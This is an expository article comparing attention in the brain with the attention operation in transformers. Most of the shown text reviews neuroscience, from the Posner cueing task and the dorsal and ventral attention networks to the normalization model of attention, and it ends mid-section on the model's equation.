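# Attention in the brain and in transformers, and whether attention weights explain what a model does

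## Two meanings of attention

Attention has two technical meanings. In psychology and neuroscience, it refers to how the brain selects some signals to process more fully than others, as when a listener follows one voice in a crowded room. In machine learning, it refers to an operation in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The operation moves information between the words of a text by taking weighted averages. The shared name encourages people to assume that the operation resembles what brains do, and that its weights show what a model relied on when it produced an answer.

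### A contested word

William James, one of the founders of experimental psychology, wrote that "Everyone knows what attention is". Researchers have since used the word for alertness, long periods of concentration and eye movements, among other things. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, finds a common core in the flexible control of limited computational resources. Eye movements are a simple example. Only the fovea, a small central patch of the retina, sees in fine detail, and a person can point it at only one place at a time, so each eye movement allocates a limited resource. A lens that always blurred the left half of the picture would also favour some signals over others, but it would not fit the definition because it could not change from one moment to the next.

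In *No one knows what attention is* (2019), Hommel, Chapman and colleagues argue that searching for a core of attention is a mistake. Textbooks credit attention with abilities such as picking out events, binding the features of an object together, searching a scene, dividing effort between tasks and steering the eyes, but behavioural and neural evidence shows that most of these can be separated. The paper's sharper complaint is that psychologists use "attention" both for the phenomenon to be explained and for the process that supposedly explains it. A psychologist might say that someone responded faster to a light on the left because her attention was there, then cite the faster response as evidence that it was there. Hommel and colleagues would stop using the term as a label for any one system and study the many selection processes directly.

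*Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) does not go that far. It keeps selection as the organising idea, while conceding that selection covers only about half of the word's current meanings. For most purposes, "attention" does little harm as a name for a family of effects, but it does harm when it is treated as their cause. The objection also applies to comparisons with machines, because nobody can say whether a transformer attends as a brain does without first specifying which of the brain's selection processes they mean.

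### The operation in a transformer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants build their answers by repeating that prediction, one token at a time. A token is the model's unit of input, which can be a word, a piece of a word or, in models that process pictures, a small patch of the image.

For each token the model holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long. The numbers encode the information the model has computed about that token so far. A layer is one round of processing that takes in the vectors of all the tokens and outputs revised ones. Large models have dozens of layers, so by the later ones a token's vector can carry a lot of information about the surrounding text.

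Attention is the step in a transformer layer that passes information between tokens. To update the vector for "it" in the unfinished sentence "Anna put the cup down because it", the model uses vectors called queries and keys to compute a weight for every token up to that point. These weights add up to one. In an invented example, "cup" gets 0.7, "Anna" gets 0.1 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2. The model multiplies each token's value, another vector, by that token's weight and uses the sum of the results to update the vector for "it". The 0.7 is only the weight of "cup" in this average, and the model does a good deal more computation before it produces the next word. The weight therefore doesn't establish that the model took "it" to mean the cup, though that may well be right.

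### Goals, events and eye movements

Psychologists draw several distinctions within attention, and two of them are easy to confuse. The first is based on what directs attention. The observer's goals or instructions direct endogenous attention (also called top-down or voluntary attention), while events in the surroundings capture exogenous attention (also called bottom-up or stimulus-driven attention) regardless of what the observer is trying to do. The second is based on whether the eyes move. In overt attention they move to the place of interest, while in covert attention they stay where they are and only the processing shifts.

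Encyclopedia entries sometimes run these together, as though endogenous attention were the covert kind and exogenous attention the overt kind. All four combinations occur:

| | Overt: the eyes move | Covert: the eyes stay still |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Scanning a shelf for a particular book | Looking straight ahead while waiting for a signal on the left |
| Exogenous | Glancing at a sudden flash | Looking straight ahead while a flash on the left speeds up responses there |

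The laboratory work in this section mostly concerns the right-hand column. Lindsay points out a practical advantage of having subjects keep their eyes still. The image on the retina can be identical in two conditions, so any difference in performance must come from how the brain processes it.

Evidence from patients indicates that covert attention is partly separate from eye movement. Posner, Cohen and Rafal (1982), in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, tested people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that takes away voluntary eye movements, especially vertical ones. Patients who could not move their eyes up or down still responded faster to a target above or below the centre when a cue had just appeared there. But attention shifted more slowly in those directions. In a follow-up with four patients, a cue to the left or right produced an advantage within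 50 milliseconds, while a cue above or below gave no clear advantage until a second had passed. Attention and eye movement are therefore separable, but damage to one system seems to hamper the other. Three decades later, Posner (2014), in *Orienting of attention*, still described the relation as unsettled. He favoured an intermediate degree of dependence, perhaps a product of how infants learn to coordinate the two.

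Attention also differs in what a person selects. In spatial attention, the person selects a place, and in feature-based attention, a property such as a colour or an orientation, wherever it appears. People told to expect stripes of a certain tilt detect faint stripes of that tilt better than faint stripes of other tilts. Many visual neurons have a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. Attending to a place mainly involves neurons whose receptive fields cover it, whereas attending to red involves neurons that respond most strongly to red, wherever in view their receptive fields lie.

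### The Posner cueing task

The standard way to measure covert spatial attention is a task that Posner and his collaborators developed in the 1970s. A participant stares at the centre of a screen and presses a key as soon as a target appears to the left or right. A cue appears shortly before the target. A central cue, typically an arrow at the point of fixation, has to be interpreted, and researchers use it to study endogenous attention. A peripheral cue, such as a box that brightens at a possible target location, draws attention exogenously. The target appears at the cued location on valid trials and elsewhere on invalid trials. On neutral trials, the cue does not indicate a side.

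Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, ran a version with central arrows that pointed to the correct side 80% of the time. Twelve volunteers pressed a key whenever a letter appeared. They took 249 milliseconds on average when the arrow was right, 266 after a neutral plus sign and 297 when the arrow was wrong. Compared with the plus sign, a correct arrow saved 17 milliseconds and a wrong one added 31. Posner later explained the imbalance by arguing that a target appearing on an empty screen attracts attention well by itself, so a correct arrow helps little, but a person already attending to the wrong place must first disengage from it.

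These differences are small, and sceptics had two simpler explanations. Any advance information might help, or people might just be readier to press the key when they expect something on the left. Posner and his co-authors tested the first idea in the same experiment by sometimes telling people which letter was likely to appear, which made almost no difference to detection speed. To test the second, they had people move a switch up or down according to whether the target lay above or below a line, so that hasty responses would show up as mistakes. People were still faster when the target appeared where they expected it and slower when it didn't, though the effects were smaller, and error rates did not differ significantly.

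A subtler version of the objection was that people lower their threshold for responding at the likely place and raise it at the unlikely one. Posner and colleagues admitted that this was harder to answer, and tested it by naming two likely places on the same trial. If observers could set a separate threshold for each place, both should have benefited. But the second most likely place gained about 16 milliseconds over an unlikely one when it was next to the most likely place, and only about 5 milliseconds when it was not. That pattern fits a single focus of attention that can widen but not split, at least for detecting simple lights.

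Newer experiments often measure accuracy with faint targets, using a statistic called d′ that separates sensitivity to a signal from willingness to report one. In *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation*, Lee and Carrasco (2026) asked people to judge the tilt of faint stripes while an eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre. Both central and peripheral cues improved performance at the attended place and worsened it at the unattended one, so the effect of attention is not limited to faster responses.

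The two kinds of cue differ most clearly in timing. According to the literature that Lee and Carrasco summarise, endogenous attention takes roughly 300 milliseconds to deploy and can then last for many seconds, while exogenous attention peaks at about 120 milliseconds and fades. The exact figures depend on the task. In *Spatial attention in encoding letter combinations* (2021), a peripheral cue helped most at 50 milliseconds, the shortest delay tested, and a central cue helped most at 600 milliseconds, the longest, so the true peaks may lie outside the tested range.

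One experiment shows both processes within half a second. Posner, Cohen and Rafal brightened a box on one side but placed the target on the opposite side 80% of the time, and participants knew where to expect it. Just after the cue, they still responded faster to targets at the brightened box. By 300 milliseconds, they were faster on the opposite side, where the target was likely. The flash had drawn their attention against their own interest, and they had then moved it themselves.

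Cue and process do not match perfectly, however. People see arrows every day, and *Attention to space and time* (2023) reviews findings that an arrow shifts attention even when it predicts nothing. A central arrow therefore probably triggers some involuntary orienting as well as voluntary orienting, which is a reason for caution about studies that use "arrow" and "endogenous" as synonyms.

### Inhibition of return

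Exogenous attention has an after-effect called inhibition of return. If the target appears late enough after a peripheral cue, people respond more slowly at the cued place than at the other one. Michel and Busch (2023), in *No evidence for rhythmic sampling in inhibition of return*, replicated this with 39 participants and 25 delays, using a cue that marked the target's location exactly half the time. People responded faster at the cued place when the delay was 42 milliseconds, but more slowly when it was 292 or 500 milliseconds. Earlier work put the switch from faster to slower responses at about 225 milliseconds and found that the slowing can last as long as three seconds.

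The usual explanation is that the effect helps people explore. After checking a place and finding nothing, a person does better to look elsewhere, which requires a short-lived record of where they have looked. A rival theory holds that attention samples the scene rhythmically, several times a second, so it would periodically return to the cued place. Michel and Busch tested delays spaced closely enough to look for such returns. When they restricted their models to the relevant range of three to eight cycles per second, a purely rhythmic model was not the best fit for any of the 39 people.

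Posner, Cohen and Rafal report that central cues produce no such inhibition. Exogenous attention therefore differs from endogenous attention in more than speed. A model of exogenous attention would need some memory of recent locations as well as a way to favour whatever stands out.

### Observing and intervening

In the cueing task, the experimenter decides which cue appears, so if responses are faster after a valid cue, the cue caused the difference. But the task doesn't show what happened between the cue and the response. Saying that "attention moved" names this unknown step without explaining it, which is the circularity that Hommel and colleagues criticize. Explaining it requires looking inside the brain.

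Researchers often study attention in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen levels that rise and fall with the activity of nearby neurons. fMRI covers the whole brain without surgery, but its signal lags by seconds and pools very large numbers of cells. A more important limitation is that fMRI only observes activity, so it cannot by itself show what causes a shift of attention. A region that becomes active whenever people shift attention may be producing the shift, responding to a shift that began elsewhere, or preparing an eye movement that usually accompanies one.

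In an intervention, researchers change the suspected cause and observe what follows. For example, the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps to control eye movements, is active during attention tasks. That activity alone does little to show that the area contributes to attention. But Lindsay reports that when researchers stimulated its neurons with currents too weak to move the eyes, the effects resembled those of covert attention.

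Individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, appear to track where attention is, and damage there often leaves patients neglecting part of space. Yet Hommel and colleagues cite experiments in which inactivating the region biased free choices between targets but not decisions based on visual evidence. Whether a region matters can depend on the task, and recording its activity would not show which tasks depend on it. Interventions also have limits. Stimulation shows that a region can produce an effect, but not that it normally does, and after a region is silenced, another may take over its function.

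The same gap exists in a language model but is much easier to study there. An attention weight is an exact observation. A researcher can also overwrite the weight, run the model again on the same text and compare the outputs, without the imprecision of an electrode in living tissue.

This raises two questions. The first is how similar the brain's attention and the transformer's are when compared operation by operation. The second is whether a model's attention weights explain its output. In the sentence about Anna, the second question is whether the model would have continued differently if the attention weight on "cup" had been 0.1 instead of 0.7.

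## The brain networks that direct attention

In the 1990s, imaging studies began to show what the brain does between the cue and the response in the Posner task. In 2002, the neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman drew these results together to propose that two networks of brain areas control attention. In their account, which still shapes much of the field, the dorsal attention network directs attention according to goals and expectations, while the ventral attention network detects important events outside the current focus and interrupts the dorsal network.

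### The regions and how researchers told them apart

Dorsal here means towards the top of the brain. The dorsal network occupies both hemispheres. Its core regions are the frontal eye fields, the superior parietal lobule and the neighbouring intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the back of the head. The ventral network lies lower, mostly in the right hemisphere. It consists of the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and parts of the ventral frontal cortex.

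The evidence for two networks comes from two comparisons within the cueing task. After a central cue, when the person knows where to expect the target but it has not yet appeared, dorsal regions become active but ventral regions do not. Targets at the uncued place produce a stronger response in both networks than targets at the cued place, so the ventral regions differ from the dorsal ones in responding to the target but not to the cue.

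The fMRI signal is slow, so activity from the cue overlaps with activity from the target. In *An event-related functional magnetic resonance imaging study of voluntary and stimulus-driven orienting...*, Kincade, Abrams and colleagues (2005) separated the two. They found more preparatory activity in the frontal eye fields and intraparietal sulcus when people shifted attention voluntarily than when a conspicuous stimulus triggered the shift.

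The same grouping appears when people lie in the scanner without a task. Corbetta, Patel and Shulman (2008), in *The Reorienting System of the Human Brain*, review studies of fluctuations in the resting fMRI signal slower than one cycle every ten seconds. Activity in the dorsal regions rises and falls together, as does activity in the ventral regions, with almost no overlap between the two sets. The exception is part of the right middle frontal gyrus, which correlates with both sets and may connect them. These correlations are good evidence that the regions form two groups, but they don't show what each group does.

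### One trial from cue to response

When a person looking at the centre of a screen sees an arrow pointing left, the frontal eye fields and the intraparietal sulcus become active and stay active while the person waits. Each hemisphere mainly represents the opposite side of space, so expecting something on the left raises activity most in the right hemisphere. Tosoni, Capotosto and colleagues (2023) report in *Neuroimaging evidence supporting a dual-network architecture for the control of visuospatial attention* that a region near the midline, in the superior parietal lobule, responds briefly when attention moves. The frontal eye fields and more lateral parts of the intraparietal sulcus stay active for as long as attention remains in place.

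These regions then bias the visual cortex, where activity changes before the target appears. In several studies, the strength of this anticipatory activity predicted how well people then performed. Electrical recordings from the scalp show a related drop in alpha and beta rhythms over the back of the head. Tosoni and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers disrupted dorsal regions before the target appeared, using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which delivers magnetic pulses through the skull. The pulses altered the alpha rhythm and made people worse at the task, so the preparatory activity contributes to performance.

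Now the target appears on the right, where the person did not expect it. According to the 2002 proposal, the ventral network detects it and sends the dorsal network a signal that works like a circuit breaker, interrupting attention to the left side. The dorsal network then moves attention to the right. The person presses the key a little later than if the arrow had given no direction.

fMRI is too slow to check this order of events. Magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, can do better, and Tosoni and colleagues report a study that used it while people held their attention on one side until a cue told them to shift. A slow rhythm called theta first grew stronger in both networks. A lasting drop in the low beta rhythm followed in the dorsal network alone, and its size correlated with performance. Tosoni and colleagues interpret the first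 change as an alert and the second as the shift itself. That supports a special role for the dorsal network in moving attention, but an alert that appears in both networks is weak support for the idea that one of them interrupts the other.

### The priority map

Many researchers believe that parietal cortex holds a priority map, in which activity at each point marks how strongly the corresponding location competes for attention. The best-studied candidate in monkeys is the lateral intraparietal area, the probable counterpart of the human intraparietal sulcus. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area have receptive fields in different parts of the scene, so their combined activity can work as a map. Attention goes to the location with the highest activity, and the eyes often follow.

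Goals can shape the map, as in Lindsay's example of a person searching for a blue X in a crowded display. Feature-based attention makes neurons tuned to blue or to the shape of an X fire more across the whole visual field, and the increase is largest where something blue or X-shaped is. A blue O or a red X therefore gains some priority, and the blue X gains the most because it matches both features. A green O matches neither, but it may still stand out enough to draw attention if it is the only green item. The brain has to compute the map again after each eye movement. Inhibition of return would fit in as a temporary reduction in priority at places the person has just checked.

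Researchers disagree about whether the parietal map records only how conspicuous each place is, in which case "salience map" would be the better name. In a review, Lindsay leans towards this view, reporting that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area respond to conspicuous distractors that are irrelevant to the task, while the frontal eye fields respond less to distractors and seem to supply the signals from goals. Tosoni and colleagues describe several maps within the dorsal network, which encode behavioural relevance as well as location and change with both endogenous and exogenous information.

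The two descriptions may both be right, but at different times. Corbetta and colleagues report that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area fire about 50 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, regardless of where the monkey is attending. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds, their activity varies with attention. The same neurons could therefore represent salience at first and priority a moment later. Even so, a map could predict where attention goes without directing it.

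### Stimulating the frontal eye fields

Electrical stimulation experiments provide direct evidence about the role of the frontal eye fields in attention. A strong current at one site makes a monkey's eyes jump to a particular place, and a current at another site sends them somewhere else. Experimenters can therefore find the place a site represents, then lower the current until the eyes stay still. If the same tissue also directs covert attention, the weak current should shift attention to that place without moving the eyes.

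In *Control of eye movements and spatial attention*, Moore and Fallah (2001) tested this in monkeys that had to attend to a target among distractors. According to Shadlen (2002), the animal earned a reward for detecting a change in the target's intensity. Weak stimulation improved performance, but only when the target lay in the part of space the stimulated neurons represented. A general boost in alertness would have helped wherever the target was, so the effect must have been specific to that location.

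Two years later, Moore and Armstrong looked for the effect inside the visual system (*Selective gating of visual signals by microstimulation of frontal cortex*, 2003). They stimulated the frontal eye fields of two monkeys while recording from 64 neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. The monkeys had no attention task and only had to keep looking at a central point. A bar appeared in the recorded neuron's receptive field, at an orientation to which the neuron responded either strongly or weakly. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds later, they applied a 50-millisecond train of pulses, at an average of 55% of the current needed to move the eyes. They then compared the neuron's firing over the next 70 milliseconds with its firing on trials without stimulation.

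In the 33 cases where the stimulated site and the V4 neuron represented the same place, stimulation raised the neuron's response to the bar. The increase was largest, averaging 10.4 spikes per second, when the bar had the neuron's preferred orientation and a distractor was present elsewhere. That was more than 20% of the neurons' average initial response to the preferred bar, which was 48 spikes per second, and about the increase other researchers had recorded in V4 when trained monkeys paid attention. In the 30 cases where the site and the neuron represented different places, stimulation lowered the response to the preferred bar by 5.1 spikes per second when a distractor was present, and made no difference with the other displays.

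The results also counted against two other explanations. Some V4 neurons send fibres to the frontal eye fields, and the current might have travelled backwards along them and excited V4 directly. But that would have made the neurons fire more even with nothing in their receptive fields, and they did not. The current might also have caused tiny eye movements that moved the bar across the receptive field, but that would have raised responses whether or not the two places matched. Moore and Armstrong concluded that the current had activated a network that controls gain, the factor that multiplies a neuron's response.

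The effect seems to depend on a visible stimulus more in some areas than in others. In *Bottom-up dependent gating of frontal signals in early visual cortex* (2008), researchers stimulated the frontal eye fields of two monkeys and used fMRI to measure the effects across the whole brain. Activity in higher visual areas changed strongly with or without a visible stimulus, while early visual areas were affected only when a stimulus was present.

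TMS allows a cruder version of these experiments in people. The review *Concurrent TMS-fMRI* describes work in which pulses over the right frontal eye field lowered activity in the parts of early visual cortex that represent the centre of view and raised it in the parts that represent the periphery. In another experiment, pulses raised activity in a motion-sensitive area when people attended to moving dots, and in a face-sensitive area when they attended to a face. *Manipulation of Pre-Target Activity on the Right Frontal Eye Field Enhances Conscious Visual Perception in Humans* (2012) reports that stimulation just before a faint target helped people to detect it. With spatial cues added, stimulation helped only when the cue was correct, so the effect of a pulse depends on what the network is already doing.

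The review *Top-Down Control of Visual Attention by the Prefrontal Cortex* (2017) concludes that activity in the frontal eye fields is sufficient to produce attention-like changes in V4. This does not show that the frontal eye fields act on V4 directly, because they connect to many other areas, and a current applied to them could work through any of those areas.

### Spatial neglect

Strokes provide another kind of causal evidence, though researchers can't control which areas they damage. Some patients with damage to the right hemisphere develop spatial neglect, in which they fail to notice or respond to things on their left. A patient asked to cross out every mark on a sheet of paper may leave the left side untouched. Neglect is less common after damage to the left hemisphere.

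The damage usually lies in ventral frontal or temporoparietal cortex, in or near the ventral network. This is puzzling because regions of that network show little preference for one side of space over the other. The dorsal network does have that preference, but it is physically intact in many of these patients.

Corbetta and colleagues explain this by arguing that damage to the ventral network disrupts the dorsal one. In their stroke patients, the left parietal cortex was overactive during attention tasks, and more so in patients with worse neglect. Since the left hemisphere directs attention to the right, an overactive left side would pull attention that way. Brain activity at rest pointed to the same imbalance. In healthy people, activity in the left and right intraparietal sulci rises and falls together, but after the stroke it no longer did, even when neither sulcus was damaged. The loss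 of coordination was greater in patients with more severe neglect, and coordination recovered over nine months as the neglect improved.

On this view, ventral damage directly makes patients slow and less alert overall, not just on one side, and indirectly causes the spatial bias by unbalancing the dorsal network. Corbetta and Shulman (2011), in *Spatial Neglect and Attention Networks*, went further, proposing that disturbed activity across networks explains neglect better than the loss of any particular region does.

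The evidence for the indirect effect is good but correlational. A larger stroke could cause both worse neglect and worse coordination between hemispheres, and both could recover as the brain heals without one causing the other. Strokes also cut the white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions, so a patient with ventral damage has often lost connections of the dorsal network as well. Reorienting also doesn't depend on the ventral network alone. *Simultaneous modeling of reaction times and brain dynamics in a spatial cueing task* (2021) cites patients in whom damage to the intraparietal sulcus impaired it. Still, neglect is a reason to be careful about inferring a region's function from the symptoms that follow its loss. That inference would suggest that the temporoparietal junction represents the left side of space.

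### Relevance and contingent capture

The 2002 account made the ventral network the obvious candidate for exogenous attention, since conspicuous sights, sounds and touches all activate it when a person has no task. Kincade and colleagues tested this by showing participants a single red square among green ones, then asking them to identify a rotated letter. The red square gave no information about where the letter would appear, but participants did better when the letter appeared in the same place, so the square had drawn their attention. The square did not activate the ventral network, but it activated the dorsal network more than a display of randomly mixed colours did and less than a cue that people followed voluntarily.

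Other experiments that Corbetta and colleagues review had similar results. In one, a hard-to-see target that appeared at an unattended place activated ventral regions far more than a conspicuous but irrelevant checkerboard did. The ventral network seems to respond mainly to whether an event matters to the task, and much less to how bright or unusual it is.

Things a person is trying to ignore can also seem relevant if they resemble what the person is looking for. Someone looking through a crowd for a friend in a red hat is likely to notice strangers in red sweaters. Psychologists call this contingent capture, because what captures attention depends on what the person is looking for. In a brain-imaging study of the effect, participants watched a rapid stream of coloured letters at the centre of a screen and had to categorise the red ones. Occasionally, an irrelevant letter appeared off to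 the side. It interfered with the task and activated the temporoparietal junction when it was red, but not when it was green.

Contingent capture does not fit clearly into either endogenous or exogenous attention. The red letter at the side captures attention against the person's wishes, which seems exogenous, but it does so only if the person has been told to look for red. Researchers have disputed since the early 1990s whether a conspicuous object unrelated to the task can capture attention at all. The red square used by Kincade and colleagues is evidence that it can, at least when nothing else on the screen competes with it.

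Corbetta and colleagues infer that concentrating on a task suppresses the ventral network, filtering out irrelevant events so that they don't trigger a shift of attention. When people searched a stream of letters for a digit, activity in the temporoparietal junction fell below its resting level and stayed there until the digit appeared. It fell further before digits they detected than before digits they missed. In a separate study, activity fell further when people had to hold more objects in memory, and a heavy memory load also made them worse at noticing something unexpected.

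The source of the suppressing signal is less clear. The frontal eye fields and intraparietal sulcus stay active during the search and could supply it. But the anterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula, which researchers associate with controlling tasks in general, also stay active and could supply it too. Patients with damage to the upper side of the prefrontal cortex are unusually prone to distraction by irrelevant tones, which suggests that some of the control comes from the frontal cortex.

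These results led Corbetta and colleagues to abandon the simplest reading of their theory and conclude that endogenous and exogenous attention may not correspond to separate neural systems. The dorsal network orients attention in both cases, and the ventral network joins it when something relevant appears outside the current focus.

### Which network responds first

The ventral network can act as a circuit breaker only if it responds before the dorsal network shifts attention. Corbetta and colleagues found little evidence that it is fast enough. Recordings from outside the skull show dorsal responses to visual targets at 130 to 170 milliseconds. The P300, an electrical wave that researchers usually attribute to the ventral network, comes at 300 to 400 milliseconds. In Posner's experiment with arrows, people pressed the key about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected target. If the P300 took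 as long in that experiment, it would have come too late to start the shift of attention that preceded the key press.

However, the figures come from different tasks, and Corbetta and colleagues concede that nobody had run the definitive comparison. Evidence from TMS suggests the opposite, since pulses over the lower parietal cortex can disrupt reorienting as early as 90 to 120 milliseconds after the target. But the critical site changes with the task. It was the angular gyrus in one study with exogenous cues and the neighbouring supramarginal gyrus in another with endogenous cues, so the early signal may not belong to the ventral network as a whole.

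The clearest case of ventral activity coming first is from a study in which people listened to a symphony in a scanner. At the end of a movement, the ventral regions became active before the dorsal ones. Ventral activity also predicted dorsal activity in a Granger causality analysis, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. The method detects prediction rather than causation, so a third region driving both networks at different delays could produce the same result. The listeners also had no target to find and no reason to shift their attention in space.

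Corbetta and colleagues instead concluded that the dorsal network, together with structures below the cortex, probably starts the shift of attention. In their account, the ventral network makes slower adjustments in response to a surprising event, such as changing what the person expects or which task they are doing. That would explain why it also responds when a block of trials begins or ends, when there is no target to find. Tosoni and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a review fifteen years later, and described the ventral network's role as a general reset.

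### Selection history

Some influences on attention come from neither goals nor conspicuous events. In 2012 Edward Awh, Artem Belopolsky and Jan Theeuwes argued that dividing attention into top-down and bottom-up leaves out selection history, the lasting effect of what a person has selected before and the rewards that followed. For example, people who have been paid for finding red objects may still be distracted by red after the payments stop, even though red is no longer useful to them and even if it is no more conspicuous than the other colours on the screen. Corbetta and colleagues similarly observe that a ringing phone draws attention because of long-term associations in memory.

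Such capture would count as exogenous by the definitions in the previous section, since it happens whatever the person's current goal. But the term is misleading about the cause, which is what the person has learned rather than the object itself. The same red object would not affect someone with a different history.

Awh and his co-authors proposed a priority map that combines selection history with current goals and physical salience. Selection history is easy to add to such a map, because each influence only has to raise or lower activity at some location. It is harder to fit into a scheme with one network for goals and another for events. Defenders of the old division could call learned habits top-down because they are stored in the brain, but the term would then include attention that goes against a person's goals as well as attention that serves them.

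### The two networks today

The anatomical division between the dorsal and ventral networks has held up better than the functions first assigned to them. In *Dorsal and Ventral Attention Systems*, Vossel, Geng and Fink (2014) concluded that neither network controls attention in isolation. Recent experiments still start from this division. For example, *Neural dynamics of visuospatial endogenous attention* (2026), which tracks brain activity with light, describes a dorsal network for voluntary orienting and a more right-sided ventral network in its introduction.

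Researchers have since divided the ventral network further. Tosoni and colleagues describe an experiment that separately varied whether people had to shift attention and whether they expected to. The frontal regions responded to shifts only when they were unexpected. The temporoparietal junction responded to frequent, predictable shifts too, and violated expectations had an additional effect on it.

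It is also less clearly confined to the right hemisphere than the 2002 account implied. The pattern is clearly right-sided for detecting targets and for shifts of attention that a stimulus triggers, but the two hemispheres are more evenly involved when invalid trials are compared with neutral ones. *Attentional reorientation along the meridians of the visual field* (2020) found that the temporoparietal junctions on both sides took part in reorienting, whether attention moved horizontally or vertically.

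Researchers have not settled how the cortical networks work with deeper structures. In *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) describe the interaction between the cortex and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, as controversial. To study it, they silenced the colliculus while recording from the frontal eye fields.

Such experiments are much harder to design for the ventral network. Monkeys have frontal eye fields and a counterpart of the intraparietal sulcus, so researchers could learn a lot about the dorsal network by using electrodes in monkeys. But when researchers scanned humans and macaques doing the same attention task, they found no functional equivalent of the temporoparietal junction in the macaques. Researchers still disagree about whether monkeys have a ventral attention network at all. If they don't,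 causal evidence about it will have to keep coming from people, through magnetic pulses that can't be aimed precisely at one area of cortex and strokes that damage several structures at once.

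## What attention changes in neurons

Control signals from frontal and parietal cortex can improve perception only if they change the activity of neurons elsewhere. To find those changes, researchers usually record from a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looks at the centre of a screen. The picture stays the same, but the monkey attends to a stimulus in the recorded neuron's receptive field on some trials and to a stimulus on the opposite side on others.

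### Firing rates and shared noise

Neurons usually fire more when the animal attends to the stimulus in their receptive field. Lindsay puts the typical increase at 20 to 30%, with larger effects in later visual areas. A neuron that fires 40 spikes per second when the animal ignores a stimulus might fire about 50 when the animal attends to it. Feature-based attention raises the firing of neurons that prefer the attended feature and lowers the firing of neurons that prefer very different ones.

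Neurons are also noisy, so the same picture shown twice produces different numbers of spikes. Attention reduces this variability. It lowers the Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. It also lowers noise correlations, the tendency of two neurons to fire more than usual, or less than usual, on the same trials.

Noise correlations matter if the brain pools the signals of many neurons, because averaging mostly cancels independent fluctuations but not shared ones. If 100 neurons each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, their average has a variance of 0.01. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is about 0.11, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 0.1. With 100 neurons, halving the correlation to 0.05 cuts the variance to about 0.06, even though no single neuron has become more reliable.

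*Attention improves performance primarily by reducing interneuronal correlations* (Cohen and Maunsell, 2009) measured the size of this effect by recording from dozens of V4 neurons at once. Lower correlations accounted for more than 80% of the improvement in the population's signal. Changes in individual neurons, including the higher firing rates researchers had assumed were responsible, accounted for only a small part.

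The 80% describes how much better the recorded neurons could, in principle, distinguish stimuli, but it does not show that the monkey's brain used the improvement. Shared noise also does little harm if it doesn't resemble the change the animal is trying to detect. In *Learning and attention reveal a general relationship between population activity and behavior* (2018), Ni, Ruff and colleagues came closer to linking the noise to behaviour by comparing attention, which improves performance within moments, with perceptual learning, which improves it slowly. The relation between shared noise and performance was the same for both, and the noise lay along the dimensions of neural activity that the animals used to make their decisions. That makes it more likely that the noise matters, but some other process could still reduce the noise and separately improve performance.

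### Synchrony

Attention changes the timing of spikes as well as their number. Within a visual area, neurons that represent the attended stimulus fire more synchronously in the gamma band, which Lindsay gives as 30 to 70 cycles per second. Spikes that arrive together have a stronger effect on the neurons that receive them, so synchrony could give an attended stimulus more influence without extra spikes. Attention also increases synchrony between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4. The pulvinar, part of the thalamus deep in the brain, appears to coordinate the two areas.

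It is harder to establish whether the brain uses this synchrony. A group of neurons that receives stronger input might fire more rhythmically as a side effect, and the rhythm would then accompany attention without helping to route signals. Recording both areas at once can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same correlation would appear either way.

### Biased competition

Neurons in later visual areas often have receptive fields large enough to contain several objects, but a neuron has only one firing rate at any moment. In 1985, Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone reported that when a receptive field contained two stimuli and the neuron preferred one of them, it fired much more when the monkey attended to the preferred stimulus than when the monkey attended to the other. They suggested that the receptive field in effect shrinks around whatever the animal attends to.

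Desimone and John Duncan proposed a different explanation in 1995, called biased competition. In their account, neurons that represent different stimuli compete, and attention favours the neurons that represent the attended stimulus. Attention can favour stimuli in a particular place or with a particular feature. Later experiments by Desimone, John Reynolds and Leonardo Chelazzi supported the idea. Adding a non-preferred stimulus usually lowered a neuron's response to its preferred one, and attending to the added stimulus lowered the response further. Raising the contrast of the added stimulus had a similar effect, so attention seemed to work much like strengthening the attended stimulus.

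In 1999, Carrie McAdams and John Maunsell found a simpler effect when they measured how V4 neurons responded to stripes at many orientations, with and without attention. Attention multiplied the whole tuning curve, the graph of response against orientation, without making it narrower. This suggested that attention only applies a fixed gain to each neuron's response. But a fixed gain above 1 cannot explain why a neuron fires less when the animal attends to a different stimulus in the neuron's receptive field.

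### The normalization model

Reynolds and Heeger (2009) argued in *The Normalization Model of Attention* that these findings reflect one computation under different conditions. They started from divisive normalization, in which a neuron's drive is divided by the pooled drive of its neighbours plus a constant. Researchers had introduced the idea in the early 1990s to explain features of vision unrelated to attention. For example, responses level off as contrast rises, and a pattern that cannot excite a neuron by itself can reduce its response to another pattern.

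In the model, every neuron has a receptive field centred at some position x and a preferred orientation θ. Its firing rate is

R(x, θ) = | A(x, θ) E(x, θ) / (S(x, θ) + σ) |_T

E is the stimulus drive, the response the neuron would give without any influence from attention or its neighbours. A is the attention field, which assigns a gain to each neuron. In the simplest case, the gain is 1 for most neurons and greater than 1 for those that represent the attended place or feature. S is the suppressive drive, a weighted average of A × E over neurons with a broad range of positions and preferred orientations. The constant σ controls how much contrast the neuron needs to reach half its maximum response. The bars with the subscript T mean that only the part of the result above a threshold produces spikes.

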